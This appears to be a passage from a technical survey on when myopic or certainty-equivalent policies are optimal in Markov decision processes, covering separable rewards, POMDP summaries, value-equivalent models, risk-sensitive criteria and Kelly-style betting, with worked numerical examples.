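The immediate reward is 2 higher for action one in either state. Like the rating in the left/right example, it is order-sufficient for each step alone, but an agent that follows it gets less than half the best total. Following it would be right only with a discount factor below one half, where $5 - 4\gamma$ is more than 3.

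The agent in Sobel's result still takes the future into account, because the corrected objective includes the cost of the next state. It needs no lookahead beyond that because its current action doesn't affect what its later actions are worth.

A shop's stock gives a more realistic example. The shop buys a product for 5 and sells it for 8. Each morning it has $x$ units left over and raises its stock to $y$. Demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and unsold units keep until the next day. The expected profit for the day is

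$$8\,\mathbb{E}[\text{sales}] - 5(y - x) = 5x + \bigl(8\,\mathbb{E}[\text{sales}] - 5y\bigr).$$

The reward is separable if the action is the stock level $y$ rather than the size of the order. The transitions also meet the condition, because tomorrow's leftover stock depends on $y$ and demand but not on how much of $y$ the shop already had.

If the shop counts only today's profit, it should stock 4 units. The fourth has a 70% chance of selling, so it brings in 5.60 on average and costs 5, while the fifth brings in only 4.80. But an unsold unit saves the shop 5 tomorrow, which is worth 4.50 today. With this saving included, even the ninth unit is worth stocking, because it adds an average of 1.60 from sales today and 3.60 from savings tomorrow, or 5.20 in total. The tenth adds only 4.85, so the shop should stock 9.

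### When the best action isn't always available

In the shop, repeatability holds because at least one customer comes each day. At most 8 units are left over, so the shop can always get back to 9. But suppose the season is about to end and the best level will drop to 3. The shop may then have 8 units left, most of which won't save it a purchase the next day. Valuing each leftover unit at 4.50 is then too high, so 9 is too high a target for the last day of the season.

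The loss can be much larger. Suppose both actions in the two-action example are available in the costly state, but the agent can only wait in the costless state. Waiting there yields 0 and returns the agent to the costly state. Its $M$ is $0 - 3.6 = -3.6$.

An agent in the costly state that always takes the highest available $M$ now alternates between action two and waiting. Leaving out the cost of the starting state, its total is

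$$\frac{3 - 0.9 \times 3.6}{1 - 0.81} \approx -1.3.$$

If it always took action one, it would get 14. Action two still has the higher $M$. $M$ correctly includes the penalty of the next state but not the loss of options there, because $M$ was derived on the assumption that no options would be lost.

Köchel (1985), in *A Note on “Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games”*, corrected oversights in Sobel's paper. Köchel showed with an example that somewhat stronger assumptions are necessary, and offered several ways to add to or change Sobel's conditions so that myopic policies are optimal from every initial state. The initial state matters in the shop too, because if it opens with 12 units in stock, it can't choose 9 on the first day.

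### Other problems with static solutions

The separable structure predates Sobel's paper. *Separable Markovian decision problems* (1967) used it for certain combinations of state and decision, with car replacement as one example. When someone trades in a car, the cost is the price of the replacement minus the value of the old car, and the next state depends only on the replacement. Keeping the old car doesn't have this structure, because next year's state depends on the current car. Such a problem is simpler than a general one, but a single static choice doesn't solve it.

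Sobel's result also covers games with several players, where repeating an equilibrium of a suitable static game gives an equilibrium of the long game. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists games with separable rewards and state-independent transitions among those that one can still write as linear programs, which standard software can solve.

Researchers later found more classes of problems that can be solved this way. Sobel (1990), in *Myopic Solutions of Affine Dynamic Models*, gave new conditions and applied them to fish farming and to competition through advertising. Sobel and Wei (2010), in *Myopic Solutions of Homogeneous Sequential Decision Processes*, included problems where the reward scales with the state, with examples from investment and revenue management. Ning and Sobel (2019), in *Easy Affine Markov Decision Processes*, considered problems in which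 parts of the state, such as a market price, change at random without the agent's influence. They described a class where the value function is affine, so each extra unit of something the agent holds adds a fixed amount to the value.

The battery on the power grid shows why it helps to separate what the operator influences from what it doesn't. Let $p$ be the current price, $x$ the current charge and $y$ the charge that the operator leaves in the battery. The profit is $p(x - y) = px - py$. The term $py$ mixes state and action, so Sobel's first condition fails. But if the operator's trades don't affect prices, the regrouping still works. The part of the total that depends on $y$ is

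$$y\,(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[p'] - p),$$

where $p'$ is the next hour's price. The operator should fill the battery if the discounted expected price for the next hour is above the current price, and empty it otherwise. Prices further ahead don't matter.

This rule assumes that the battery can fill or empty completely within an hour. Suppose it takes four hours to fill and the next five prices are 20, 19, 18, 17 and 100. Under the rule, the operator doesn't buy in the first three hours, because the price is about to fall, and then has time to fill only a quarter of the battery before the price jumps. The operator should start charging at once, but has to look at least four hours ahead to see the jump coming.

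Real problems are rarely exactly separable. Kantawala (2025), in *Epsilon-Optimal Policies for Average-Cost Separable MDPs with Perturbations*, examines how much reward an approximate separation loses when the goal is to maximise average reward per step. When the separation is exact, the best policy takes the same action in every state, the one that maximises $K(a)$ plus the average of $L$ over the states it leads to. In the example with two actions, this sum is 1 for action one and 3 for action two.

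Now suppose rewards and transitions differ from those of a separable problem by amounts proportional to a small number $\varepsilon$. Kantawala shows that keeping the same action loses at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. The change lowers this policy's average reward by at most $C\varepsilon$ and raises any other policy's by at most $C\varepsilon$, so the total loss is at most $2C\varepsilon$. The loss is therefore small when the deviation is very small, but the proof doesn't give the size of $C$. It depends on how much a small change in transitions alters the share of time spent in each state. That effect can be large if the agent tends to stay in one group of states for a long time.

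### When the agent can't see the whole state

In some problems, maximising the immediate reward is optimal even though actions affect later choices. Liu, Liu and Ahmad (2013), in *Sufficient Conditions on the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Opportunistic Channel Access*, study a radio user who shares several channels with others. Each channel switches randomly between free and busy. At each step the user checks $k$ channels and can transmit on up to $m$ of the free ones, earning a reward of 1 for each channel used.

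The user can't influence the channels, but its checks determine what it will know on the next step. A myopic user ignores this and checks the channels that are most likely to be free. Liu and colleagues prove that this choice is optimal over any finite number of steps if free channels tend to stay free and the user can transmit on every channel it checks ($k = m$). Under these conditions, the channels worth using now are also the ones worth knowing about for the next step.

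If the user can check two channels but use only one, the second check may be more useful for learning about an uncertain channel. The guarantee then requires the discount factor to be at most

$$\frac{1 - p_{11}}{1 - p_{01}},$$

where $p_{11}$ is the chance that a free channel stays free and $p_{01}$ the chance that a busy one becomes free. If these are 80% and 20%, the discount factor can be at most 0.25. The myopic choice may still be optimal above this limit, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

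Myopic policies can also be useful without being optimal. Krishnamurthy and Pareek (2014), in *Myopic Bounds for Optimal Policy of POMDPs*, find two myopic policies with the optimal one between them. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent doesn't see the state, so it acts on its *belief*, the probability it assigns to each state.

Suppose the states and actions are numbered, and higher-numbered actions tend to lead to higher-numbered states. The agent wants to minimise costs. Krishnamurthy and Pareek replace the cost $c_a(i)$ of action $a$ in state $i$ with

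$$c_a(i) + g(i) - \rho \sum_j p_a(i,j)\,g(j),$$

where $\rho$ is the discount factor and $p_a(i,j)$ the chance of moving to state $j$. This is another form of potential shaping, so the optimal policy stays the same for any function $g$, but the myopic policy usually changes.

If some $g$ makes the new costs rise with the state number, higher-numbered actions lead to higher costs later. A myopic agent, which minimises only the current cost, ignores these later costs, so its action number is an upper limit on the optimal one. Another function can make the costs fall with the state number, and the myopic action for those costs is then a lower limit. Where the two limits are equal, they give the optimal action without any lookahead. The proof also needs several conditions on transitions and observations. Krishnamurthy and Pareek argue that the conditions in earlier results of this kind, by Lovejoy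 in 1987 and Rieder in 1991, were so strict that no non-trivial problem could meet them.

How often the limits agree depends on the problem and on how much weight the future gets. In an example with three states, the agent chooses between a noisy measurement now and a better one later. The limits agreed for 95% of beliefs at a discount factor of 0.4 and 84% at 0.9. In an example with ten states, they agreed for 64% and 30%. If there are more than two actions, limits that disagree still rule some out, but the agent needs another method to choose among the rest.

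### Summaries that predict themselves

A belief is a summary of everything an agent has seen and done. Computing it requires a full model of the environment, so many agents use simpler summaries, such as the last few observations. A summary, like an objective, can be good enough for one step but not for several.

Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give conditions under which nothing is lost by acting on a summary. Let $H_t$ be the full history up to step $t$ and $Z_t$ the summary, which the agent updates from its previous value, the latest action and the new observation. It is an *information state* if it meets two requirements:

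- It predicts the current reward as well as the full history does: $\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid H_t, A_t] = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid Z_t, A_t]$.
- It predicts its own next value as well as the full history does: $\Pr(Z_{t+1} \mid H_t, A_t) = \Pr(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t, A_t)$.

The first requirement is enough for a one-step problem. The second, a form of *closure*, ensures that the summary still suffices after another step. When both hold, the summaries act as the states of an ordinary Markov decision process. Sinha and Mahajan show that the best policy for this process is as good as any policy that uses the full history.

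Suppose a machine earns 10 a day while it runs. Hidden wear doesn't affect its output, but if the machine goes three days without a service, it breaks down at the end of the third. The repair costs 20 and takes a day, during which the machine produces nothing. A service costs 4, doesn't interrupt production and makes the machine as good as new.

When the machine is running, today's reward is 10 without a service and 6 with one. An agent that sees only "running" can therefore predict today's reward exactly, but not whether the machine will run tomorrow. That depends on the time since the last service, and the agent can't tell the first day from the third.

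| Policy | Average per day |
|---|---|
| Never service | 2.5 |
| Service every day | 6 |
| Service at random, on about 72% of days | 6.7 |
| Service on the third day | 8.7 |

An agent that acts on "running" alone and uses the same rule every day can follow only the first three policies. Acting at random helps a little, because it avoids some services without causing many breakdowns. Sinha and Mahajan point out that random policies can be better than deterministic ones when the summary isn't an information state. They also show that changing the rule over time can help. Here, an agent with a calendar could service the machine every third day and get the full 8.7.

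Adding the number of days since the last service or repair turns the summary into an information state, so the agent doesn't need to see the wear. A record of the last two days would also be enough for this machine, but not for one that runs for ten days between services. Sinha and Mahajan give such a fixed window of recent observations and actions as a simple example of a summary that generally fails the requirements, though reinforcement learning often uses one.

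### Models that are right about values

An agent that plans ahead needs a model of how the world responds to its actions. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) require the model to give the right results only in the calculations the agent uses it for, so it can be wrong in other details.

The basic calculation is the *Bellman update*. It takes a function $v$ that gives each state a number, and works out what a state would be worth if the agent followed policy $\pi$ for one step and then received $v$ of the next state:

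$$T_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}[r(s,A) + \gamma v(S')].$$

Repeating the update from any starting function brings the result closer and closer to the true value function $V_\pi$. Let $\tilde{T}_\pi$ be the same update with the model's rewards and transitions. The model is *value equivalent* to the world, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if $\tilde{T}_\pi v = T_\pi v$ for every policy $\pi$ and function $v$ in those sets.

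How strict this test is depends on the functions and policies it uses. If the only function is $v = 0$, the update returns the immediate reward, so a model passes if its rewards are right, even if all its transitions are wrong. Fewer models pass as Grimm and colleagues add functions and policies, and only a perfect model passes if the sets include all functions and policies.

A small example shows why a match on one step may not be enough. From the start, left leads to room X and right leads to room Y, and neither move earns a reward. The agent then earns 1 in X or 0 in Y, and the task ends. The model has the right rewards but swaps the two rooms, so it predicts that left leads to Y. The table gives the value of each move from the start, beginning with $v = 0$ and using $\gamma = 0.9$.

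| Updates | Left, true | Left, model | Right, true | Right, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The model and the world agree after one update, in every state and under every policy, but after a second update the wrong move has the higher value in the model. This happens because the first update gave X a value of 1 and Y a value of 0, and the test had never checked the model on a function that gives the two rooms different values.

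Closure rules this out. A set of functions is closed under Bellman updates if updating any function in the set, with any of the policies, gives another function in the set. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, prove that if the set is closed, a model that matches the world for one update matches it for any number. For two updates, the proof is

$$\tilde{T}_\pi \tilde{T}_\pi v = \tilde{T}_\pi(T_\pi v) = T_\pi T_\pi v.$$

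The first equality holds because the model is right about $v$. The second holds because $T_\pi v$ is also in the set, so the model is right about it too. The same argument works for every further update. In the example, the set containing only $v = 0$ isn't closed, because the first update leads out of it. Adding the missing function would have exposed the error at once, since the model sends "left" to the wrong room. (These functions describe average totals. A designer who also cares about risk needs closure for more than averages.)

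The result doesn't work in reverse. Suppose an agent alternates between two states, earning 1 when it leaves the first and 0 when it leaves the second. Now take a model in which the agent stays in its starting state forever, earning about 0.53 per step in the first state or 0.47 in the second. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this model matches the world after every even number of updates, whatever the starting function, but generally not after just one. In the limit, it gives both states exactly the right value, even though all its transitions are wrong.

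Such a model can still be useful for planning. If it gives every policy the right value in every state, the best policy in the model is also the best in the world. Grimm and colleagues show that checking each policy on its own value function is enough. Since $T_\pi V_\pi = V_\pi$, the set containing only $V_\pi$ is closed under $T_\pi$. The model can then be wrong about anything that doesn't affect the values, such as the background of an image.

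This would be a modest requirement if one could check every policy. Checking the deterministic ones is enough, but their number grows exponentially with the number of states. It isn't safe to leave any out without knowing more about the problem. If an omitted policy is the only optimal one, the model may assign it too low a value and lead the agent to choose another.

MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess, Go and Atari video games with its own model, falls far short of this ideal. Grimm and colleagues argue, with some simplifications, that its training limits the model's value errors for the policy the program is currently following, but the guarantee for planning requires the same for all deterministic policies. They therefore added a training term for the values of policies that the program had followed earlier. This slightly improved the median score across 57 Atari games.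 The result fits the theory but is far from a test of it, because a few past policies are a tiny share of all possible ones.

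## Optimising under chance and risk

An agent that plans under uncertainty often replaces each random quantity with its average and solves the simpler problem. This sometimes gives the best action, but it can give a poor one even in a single step.

Suppose a shop must order stock before it knows demand, which is equally likely to be 0 or 10 units. Each unit short costs 3, and each unit left over costs 1.

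| Order | Cost if demand is 0 | Cost if demand is 10 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Ordering 5 would be perfect if demand were certain to be 5, but here it costs twice as much on average as ordering 10. A missing unit costs three times as much as a surplus one, so another unit is worth ordering as long as the chance of needing it is above 25%. For every unit up to the tenth, that chance is 50%, which can't be worked out from the average demand alone.

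Now let the cost be the square of the difference between the order $y$ and the demand $D$. The average cost is then

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-D)^2] = (y-5)^2 + 25.$$

The 25 is the variance of demand, which the shop can't influence, so the best order is the average, 5. This is true only if the same quadratic applies to shortages and surpluses. If squared shortages cost three times as much as squared surpluses, the best order is 7.5.

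The error can be larger than in the shop example. In an example from the online notes *Certainty equivalence*, an agent chooses −1 or +1, and its loss is the distance from its choice to a random number. Suppose this number is −1 with probability 99% and 99 otherwise. Its average is 0, which is equally far from both actions. If the agent breaks the tie by choosing +1, its average loss is 2.96, compared with 1 for choosing −1.

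Averages are also enough when the cost is linear in the random quantity. If the shop knows the demand but not the price, its expected bill depends only on the average price. *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* (Aldridge, 2026) shows that acting on the average then minimises expected cost whatever the available decisions, even if they must be whole numbers.

Information can still be useful. In one of Aldridge's examples, a unit costs anything between −2 and 1 with equal likelihood (a negative cost is a profit), and the agent can take at most one. The average cost is −0.5, so an agent that can't see the cost first should take the unit, for an expected profit of 0.5. If it could see the cost first, it would take the unit only when profitable and earn 2/3 on average. So an agent that can respond to a price later needs to know more about that price than its average.

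### Quadratic costs over several steps

*Certainty equivalence* is the property that replacing random quantities with their averages leaves the best action unchanged. The economists Herbert Simon and Henri Theil established it for problems with several steps in the 1950s, and Theil credits the original theorem to Simon. In *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957), Theil considers the first action of a longer strategy. In his contribution to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he gives the conditions as a quadratic objective and linear constraints (the equations that link decisions to results).

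The simplest case has one state variable $x$, such as how far a room is from its target temperature. An action $u$ and a random disturbance $w$ change it to

$$x' = ax + bu + w.$$

The disturbance has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ and doesn't depend on the state, the action or earlier disturbances. The penalty at each step is $qx^2 + ru^2$, which grows with the size of both the deviation $x$ and the action $u$.

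Suppose the lowest expected cost from the next state onwards is $p(x')^2 + k$. Its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[p(ax+bu+w)^2 + k] = p(ax+bu)^2 + p\sigma^2 + k.$$

The term with $w$ to the first power vanishes because its average is 0. The disturbance therefore adds only $p\sigma^2$, which is the same for every action, and the best action is the same as without it:

$$u = -\frac{pab}{r+pb^2}\,x.$$

Substituting this action back into the cost gives another quadratic in $x$ plus a constant. Since the cost after the last action is quadratic, the same argument works for every earlier step. The argument depends on quadratics staying quadratic after each step, which is the same kind of closure as with the models in the previous section.

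With $a = b = q = r = 1$, the agent should correct half the deviation when one action remains and 60% of it when two remain. If a room is 4 degrees too warm, the agent should cool it by 2 degrees in the first case and 2.4 in the second. Larger disturbances raise the expected cost but don't change these fractions.

If part of the disturbance is predictable, the agent replaces that part with a forecast, which it updates as it learns more. Hansen and Sargent, in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, separate this into two tasks, first finding the best plan under perfect foresight and then inserting the best forecasts. They show that a similar separation works when the agent wants a rule that is robust to errors in the model, with only the forecasts changing.

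The result depends on how chance enters. Suppose the effect of the action is uncertain, so that $b$ is random with mean 1 and variance 1. This adds $pu^2$ to the expected cost, which penalises large actions. With one action left, the agent should correct a third of the deviation instead of half.

Random multipliers are harmless in another class of problems, where costs are linear in the state. Li and Bertsekas (2026), in *Semilinear Dynamic Programming*, describe problems of the form

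$$x' = Ax + f(u) + w,$$

where both $A$ and $w$ are random, and each step costs a linear function of $x$ plus any function of $u$. If the future cost is linear in $x'$, its average depends only on the averages of $A$ and $w$, and the cost one step earlier is linear too.

For example, suppose a household's debt grows by a random factor each year, and the household weighs the effort of each payment against the expected final debt. Paying 1 less today raises the expected final debt by the product of the average growth factors, however large the debt already is, so the household needs only those averages to choose its payments. This result requires the factors to be independent from year to year. For factors that follow a Markov chain, Li and Bertsekas prove a different kind of equivalence, with a modified deterministic problem.

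Outside these classes, using averages may still be nearly right. Malinvaud (1969), in *First Order Certainty Equivalence*, showed that certainty equivalence holds approximately if the functions involved are differentiable. Intuitively, a smooth cost is almost quadratic over a short range, so averages work almost as well when disturbances are small. This argument doesn't apply to the shop, whose cost has a kink where the order equals demand. Even if demand were 4.9 or 5.1 with equal chance, ordering 5 would cost twice as much on average as ordering 5.1.

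### Limits on actions

Most real controllers have limits, such as a motor's maximum force or a tank's maximum volume. Chuang, Danielson and Borrelli (2014), in *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems*, examine when certainty equivalence remains optimal under such limits. They require the agent to respect the limits under every possible disturbance, whether it plans with the full distribution or with averages.

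With one step left, limits on the agent's actions do no harm, because the disturbance still adds the same constant to the cost of every action and so can't change which permitted action has the lowest cost. With more steps left, limits affect what the agent can repair later, which changes the future cost.

Suppose a heater can warm a room but not cool it. The room starts well below its target, and the penalty is the squared deviation from the target after each of two steps. Heating itself adds no penalty. The weather adds or subtracts 1 degree with equal chance in the first step, and nothing is random in the second.

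If the room is too cold after the first step, the heater can correct this in the second, but if it is too warm, it stays too warm and the same deviation is penalised twice. The total penalty for a deviation $d$ after the first step is therefore $d^2$ if the room is too cold and $2d^2$ if it is too warm.

An agent that ignores the weather aims exactly for the target, which gives an average loss of 1.5. Aiming a third of a degree below the target reduces the average loss to 1.33. If only the first step counted, aiming exactly for the target would be optimal.

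The future cost now consists of two quadratics that meet at the target. Chuang and colleagues use a general result that limits of this kind produce a *piecewise quadratic* cost. A disturbance adds a constant if the state stays within one piece, but if it can push the state into another, the amount it adds depends on where the agent aimed.

Chuang and colleagues turn this into a test. Working backward from the last step, they take a region in which the future cost is a single quadratic and require the next state to stay inside it whatever the disturbance. Certainty equivalence gives the best action for this restricted problem. If the added restrictions don't affect the solution, the action is also optimal for the original problem; otherwise the test is inconclusive. In a numerical example of a building with heated and cooled slabs, the test succeeded across the whole operating range. So the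 failure may not matter much for a system that rarely comes near its limits, but one has to check each system.

### Criteria other than the average

So far, the agent has minimised an average. A designer may also care about how much the total return varies or how bad the worst outcomes are. An agent can optimise the average by dynamic programming, working backward from the last step and keeping the best action in each state. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, ask which other criteria can be optimised this way.

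They show that such a criterion must have two properties:

- *Translation*: adding the same amount to two possible returns doesn't reverse their ranking. Otherwise the best action would depend on the reward already collected.
- *Independence*: mixing two gambles with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't change their ranking. Otherwise the best action in one state would depend on what might have happened in other states.

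The average square root of the return lacks the translation property. Suppose an agent can take 4 for certain or toss a coin for 0 or 10. If it has collected nothing, the certain 4 is better, because its square root is 2 and the coin toss gives an average square root of 1.58. If it has already collected 100, the coin toss is better, because it gives an average square root of 10.24, compared with 10.20 for the certain 4.

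Ranking options by their median outcome violates independence. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of reaching a room and otherwise gets 0. In the room, it can take 2 for certain or accept a gamble that gives 3 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise. Inside the room, the gamble has the higher median, 3 against 2. But from the start, the gamble has a 36% chance of giving 3, so its median is 0, while planning to take the 2 has a median of 2.

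Tail averages fail in a similar way. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level $\tau$ is the average of the worst share $\tau$ of outcomes. Suppose an agent maximises CVaR at level $\tau = 1/2$, and a fair coin sends it either to a place worth 20 or to a room where it can take 4 or gamble on 0 or 10 with equal chance. At the start, the worst half of outcomes is everything that can happen in the room, so the gamble gives 5 and the certain option 4, and the agent plans to gamble. Once it is in the room, the worst half of the gamble's outcomes is 0, so it prefers the certain 4.

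To find the criteria that remain, start with independence. Together with continuity, it implies that the criterion ranks gambles by an average utility $\mathbb{E}[f(G)]$. Two utilities rank all gambles alike only if they differ by a positive scale and a constant, as the earlier section on cancelling errors explained. Reward $c$ that the agent has already collected must therefore change $f$ only in this way:

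$$f(x+c) = \alpha(c)\,f(x) + \beta(c), \qquad \alpha(c) > 0.$$

A linear function satisfies this with $\alpha = 1$, and an exponential one satisfies it because $e^{\lambda(x+c)} = e^{\lambda c}e^{\lambda x}$. No other continuous increasing function does, except those obtained from these by scaling and adding constants.

For a finite number of steps without discounting, Marthe and colleagues prove that the only continuous criteria that work are the average, the exponential utility

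$$U_\lambda = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda G}],$$

and criteria that rank returns in the same way as one of these. ("Continuous" means that a small change in the distribution of returns causes only a small change in the criterion. Quantiles such as the median aren't continuous, but they fail independence anyway.) A negative $\lambda$ makes the agent avoid risk, and a positive one makes it seek risk. With $\lambda = -0.2$, a coin toss for 0 or 10 is worth about 2.83, whatever the agent has collected before.

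Keeping the full distribution of returns in every state doesn't enlarge the list. In the tail-average example, an agent that discards the gamble when it reaches the room can't recover the better plan by working further backward, however much it knows about the option it kept. With a fixed policy there are no choices to get wrong, so one can calculate the variance of the return step by step by tracking its average and average square together.

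### The effect of discounting

Discounting complicates even the exponential utility. After $h$ steps, the remaining return is scaled by $\gamma^h$, so the effective $\lambda$ is $\gamma^h\lambda$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the effective $\lambda$ after ten steps is about 35% of $\lambda$. Dynamic programming still works if it uses a different $\lambda$ at each step, but the best policy then changes over time, and the agent takes more risks later.

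*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a recursive criterion from Porteus (1975), which applies the same attitude to risk at every step. In the paper's example, a safe action earns 0. A risky action earns 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a state that earns −10 on every later step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the risky action has the higher average value, 0.92 against 0.83. Under the recursive criterion with a risk parameter of 0.1, the risky action is worth about −47.6 and the safe one is worth 0.

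Thoppe and colleagues also claim that this recursion gives the exponential utility of the discounted return. This seems wrong when chance affects what happens after the next step. The recursion averages first and then raises the result to the power $\gamma$, which generally differs from averaging the powers. The recursive criterion can still be a reasonable goal, but it is not the same as the exponential utility of the discounted return.

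### Adding past reward to the state

When the best action depends on the reward collected so far, one can include that reward in the state. In the square-root example, having 0 and having 100 then become two different states, each with its own best action.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) calls this extra part of the state the *stock*. Without discounting, it is the running total plus a chosen starting amount. With discounting, the agent divides it by $\gamma$ after every step, which keeps past and future rewards in the same units. The paper proves that, over a finite number of undiscounted steps, dynamic programming with stock can optimise the average of any utility function of the total.

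Tracking the stock doesn't make up for a lack of independence. In the median example, the agent has collected nothing when it enters the room, so the stock adds no information. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that for any criterion that lacks independence, the method fails in some environment.

Tail averages need one more change, which Bäuerle and Ott introduced in 2011. For a chosen threshold $b$, consider

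$$b - \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(b-G,\,0)],$$

which subtracts the average shortfall below the threshold, scaled up by $1/\tau$. The highest value this expression reaches over all thresholds is the tail average. For a fixed threshold, it is an average utility, so an agent with stock can optimise it. The designer then picks the best threshold at the start.

In the example with the two places, the best threshold is 10. Measured against that threshold, the gamble in the room has an average shortfall of 5 and the certain option a shortfall of 6. The agent keeps to its original plan because it now compares these shortfalls instead of the options' tail averages from that point on.

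Discounting again narrows the choice of utility, which must rank gambles the same way when $\gamma$ multiplies every total. Shortfalls below zero, squared distances from zero and the chance of a positive total all meet this condition, but the exponential utility doesn't. For the first three, choosing the starting stock moves the zero point to any target.

Optimising one step at a time can fail in endless problems even when the utility passes the test. Suppose an agent can either collect 1 and stop, or receive 0 and wait, and it wants the highest chance of a positive discounted return. Waiting once does no harm, because the agent can still collect a positive reward later. The same is true at every later step, so an agent that always treats waiting as harmless may never collect anything. Ávila Pires and colleagues rule this out by also requiring that a small change in the return never causes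 a large change in the criterion.

The method's drawback is that it enlarges the state with a continuous quantity that the agent has to learn about. It can still be practical. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent to play the video game Pong and made it aim for different final scores by changing its starting stock.

### Models that are right only on average

An agent that accounts for risk also needs more from its model of the world. The previous section described models that give every policy the right value, which is enough to find the policy with the best average return. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023) show in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that this isn't enough for other criteria.

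Their example has a single state with two actions. One always earns 0, and the other earns random rewards that average 0. With a discount factor of one half, the random action's return is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2. A model in which both actions always earn 0 gives every policy the right value. A designer who wants to limit variance should choose the certain action, but in this model the two actions are equally good.

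The loss can be much larger than the loss from breaking a tie. Suppose one action gives a certain reward of 89, and another gives 100 with a 90% chance and 0 otherwise. A model that replaces the gamble with a certain reward of 90, its average, still has the right expected values. But if the designer cares about the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, an agent that relies on this model picks the gamble, and that average is 0 instead of 89.

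Kastner and colleagues prove that models of this kind are reliable only for criteria that are increasing functions of the average. They also show that the worst-case loss grows as the criterion becomes more sensitive to risk.

Their complete remedy is a model that gives every policy the right distribution of returns. Such a model is enough for any risk criterion, but learning one is generally infeasible, because it can take infinitely many numbers to describe a distribution. The practical version gets only chosen statistics of the distribution right. If the criterion is a weighted sum of these statistics plus a constant, the best policy in the model is also the best policy in the real environment.

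Kastner and colleagues compared two kinds of model in three small environments. One kind matched both the average return and the average squared return, while the other matched only the average return. They trained each model 20 times and used it to plan to maximise the average of the worst half of outcomes. The model that matched both statistics led to better results in all three environments.

In a simulated option-trading task, Kastner and colleagues added learned models to an existing algorithm and trained policies for ten levels of CVaR, with only 10,000 interactions each. The model with extra statistics improved on the original algorithm at levels below about 0.8. The model that was accurate only about averages did poorly at low levels, where the worst outcomes matter most. They also compared their approach with a standard model trained to predict everything. Their approach's advantage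 grew when they added more irrelevant information to the environment.

These results support the argument that averages aren't enough. They are weaker evidence for the practical guarantee, at least in the small environments. The guarantee doesn't cover the tail average tested there, because two distributions can have the same average and average square but different averages over their worst halves.

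### Repeated bets

Betting shows how much the choice of criterion matters over many steps. Suppose a gambler can stake any share $f$ of their wealth on an even-money bet that they have a 60% chance of winning. A win multiplies their wealth by $1+f$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$.

Average wealth grows by a factor of $1 + 0.2f$ per bet, so a gambler who maximises it stakes everything each time. After ten bets, their average wealth is about 6.2 times what they started with, but they have a 99.4% chance of having lost everything.

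A gambler who maximises the average logarithm of wealth instead maximises

$$g(f) = 0.6\log(1+f) + 0.4\log(1-f).$$

This is highest where $0.6/(1+f) = 0.4/(1-f)$, which gives $f = 0.2$. The logarithm then grows by about 0.020 per bet.

| Share staked | Growth of log wealth per bet | Median wealth after 100 bets | Average wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 0.020 | 7.5 | 50.5 |
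| 40% | −0.002 | 0.78 | about 2,200 |
| 50% | −0.034 | 0.03 | about 13,800 |

Someone who stakes 40% has a far higher average wealth than someone who stakes 20%, but a few extremely lucky runs account for most of that average, and the typical result is to end with less than the starting amount of 1.

The logarithm makes each bet a separate problem. If $X_t$ is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, wealth after $n$ bets satisfies

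$$\log W_n = \log W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{n}\log(1+f_tX_t).$$

Each stake appears in only one term, and that term doesn't depend on wealth from earlier bets. The gambler can therefore maximise each term separately, so the best stake is 20% however many bets remain.

The logarithm isn't the only utility for which this works. The economist Jan Mossin showed in 1968 that power utilities, $W^a/a$ with $a$ below 1 and not equal to 0, also lead to a myopic policy if the returns are independent. In the betting example,

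$$\mathbb{E}[W_n^a] = W_0^a\prod_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[(1+f_tX_t)^a],$$

so the gambler can again choose each stake by looking at one factor. For the square root ($a = 1/2$) the best stake is about 38%, and for the more cautious utility $-1/W$ ($a = -1$) it is about 10%.

This fits the theorem by Marthe and colleagues. If the reward for each bet is the growth in log wealth, then log wealth is a sum of rewards. Since $W^a = e^{a\log W}$, power utilities are exponential utilities of total growth, with $a$ in place of $\lambda$, and log utility corresponds to the average of total growth.

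Even when returns aren't independent, a gambler with log utility can choose each stake as if it were the last. Suppose winning the first bet also lets the gambler double all their money for certain, while losing doesn't. With log utility, doubling adds $\log 2$ after a win, whatever the stake was, so the best stake is still 20%. With the square root, an extra dollar is worth more after a win because it will be doubled, and the best stake rises to about 64%. With $-1/W$, the gambler is already better off after a win and wants more protection against a loss, so the best stake falls to zero. Nils Hakansson showed in 1971 that, among these utilities, only the logarithm keeps its myopic solution when returns are correlated over time.

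Bets are often correlated in practice because the gambler doesn't know the chance of winning. If that chance is equally likely to be 50% or 70%, a win is evidence for 70% and makes later bets look better. A gambler with log utility can stake 20% of their wealth on the first bet, as if the chance were 60%. Their average utility is linear in the chance of winning, so they need only the average chance, which they update after each bet. For power utilities, the first stake also depends on how many bets remain.

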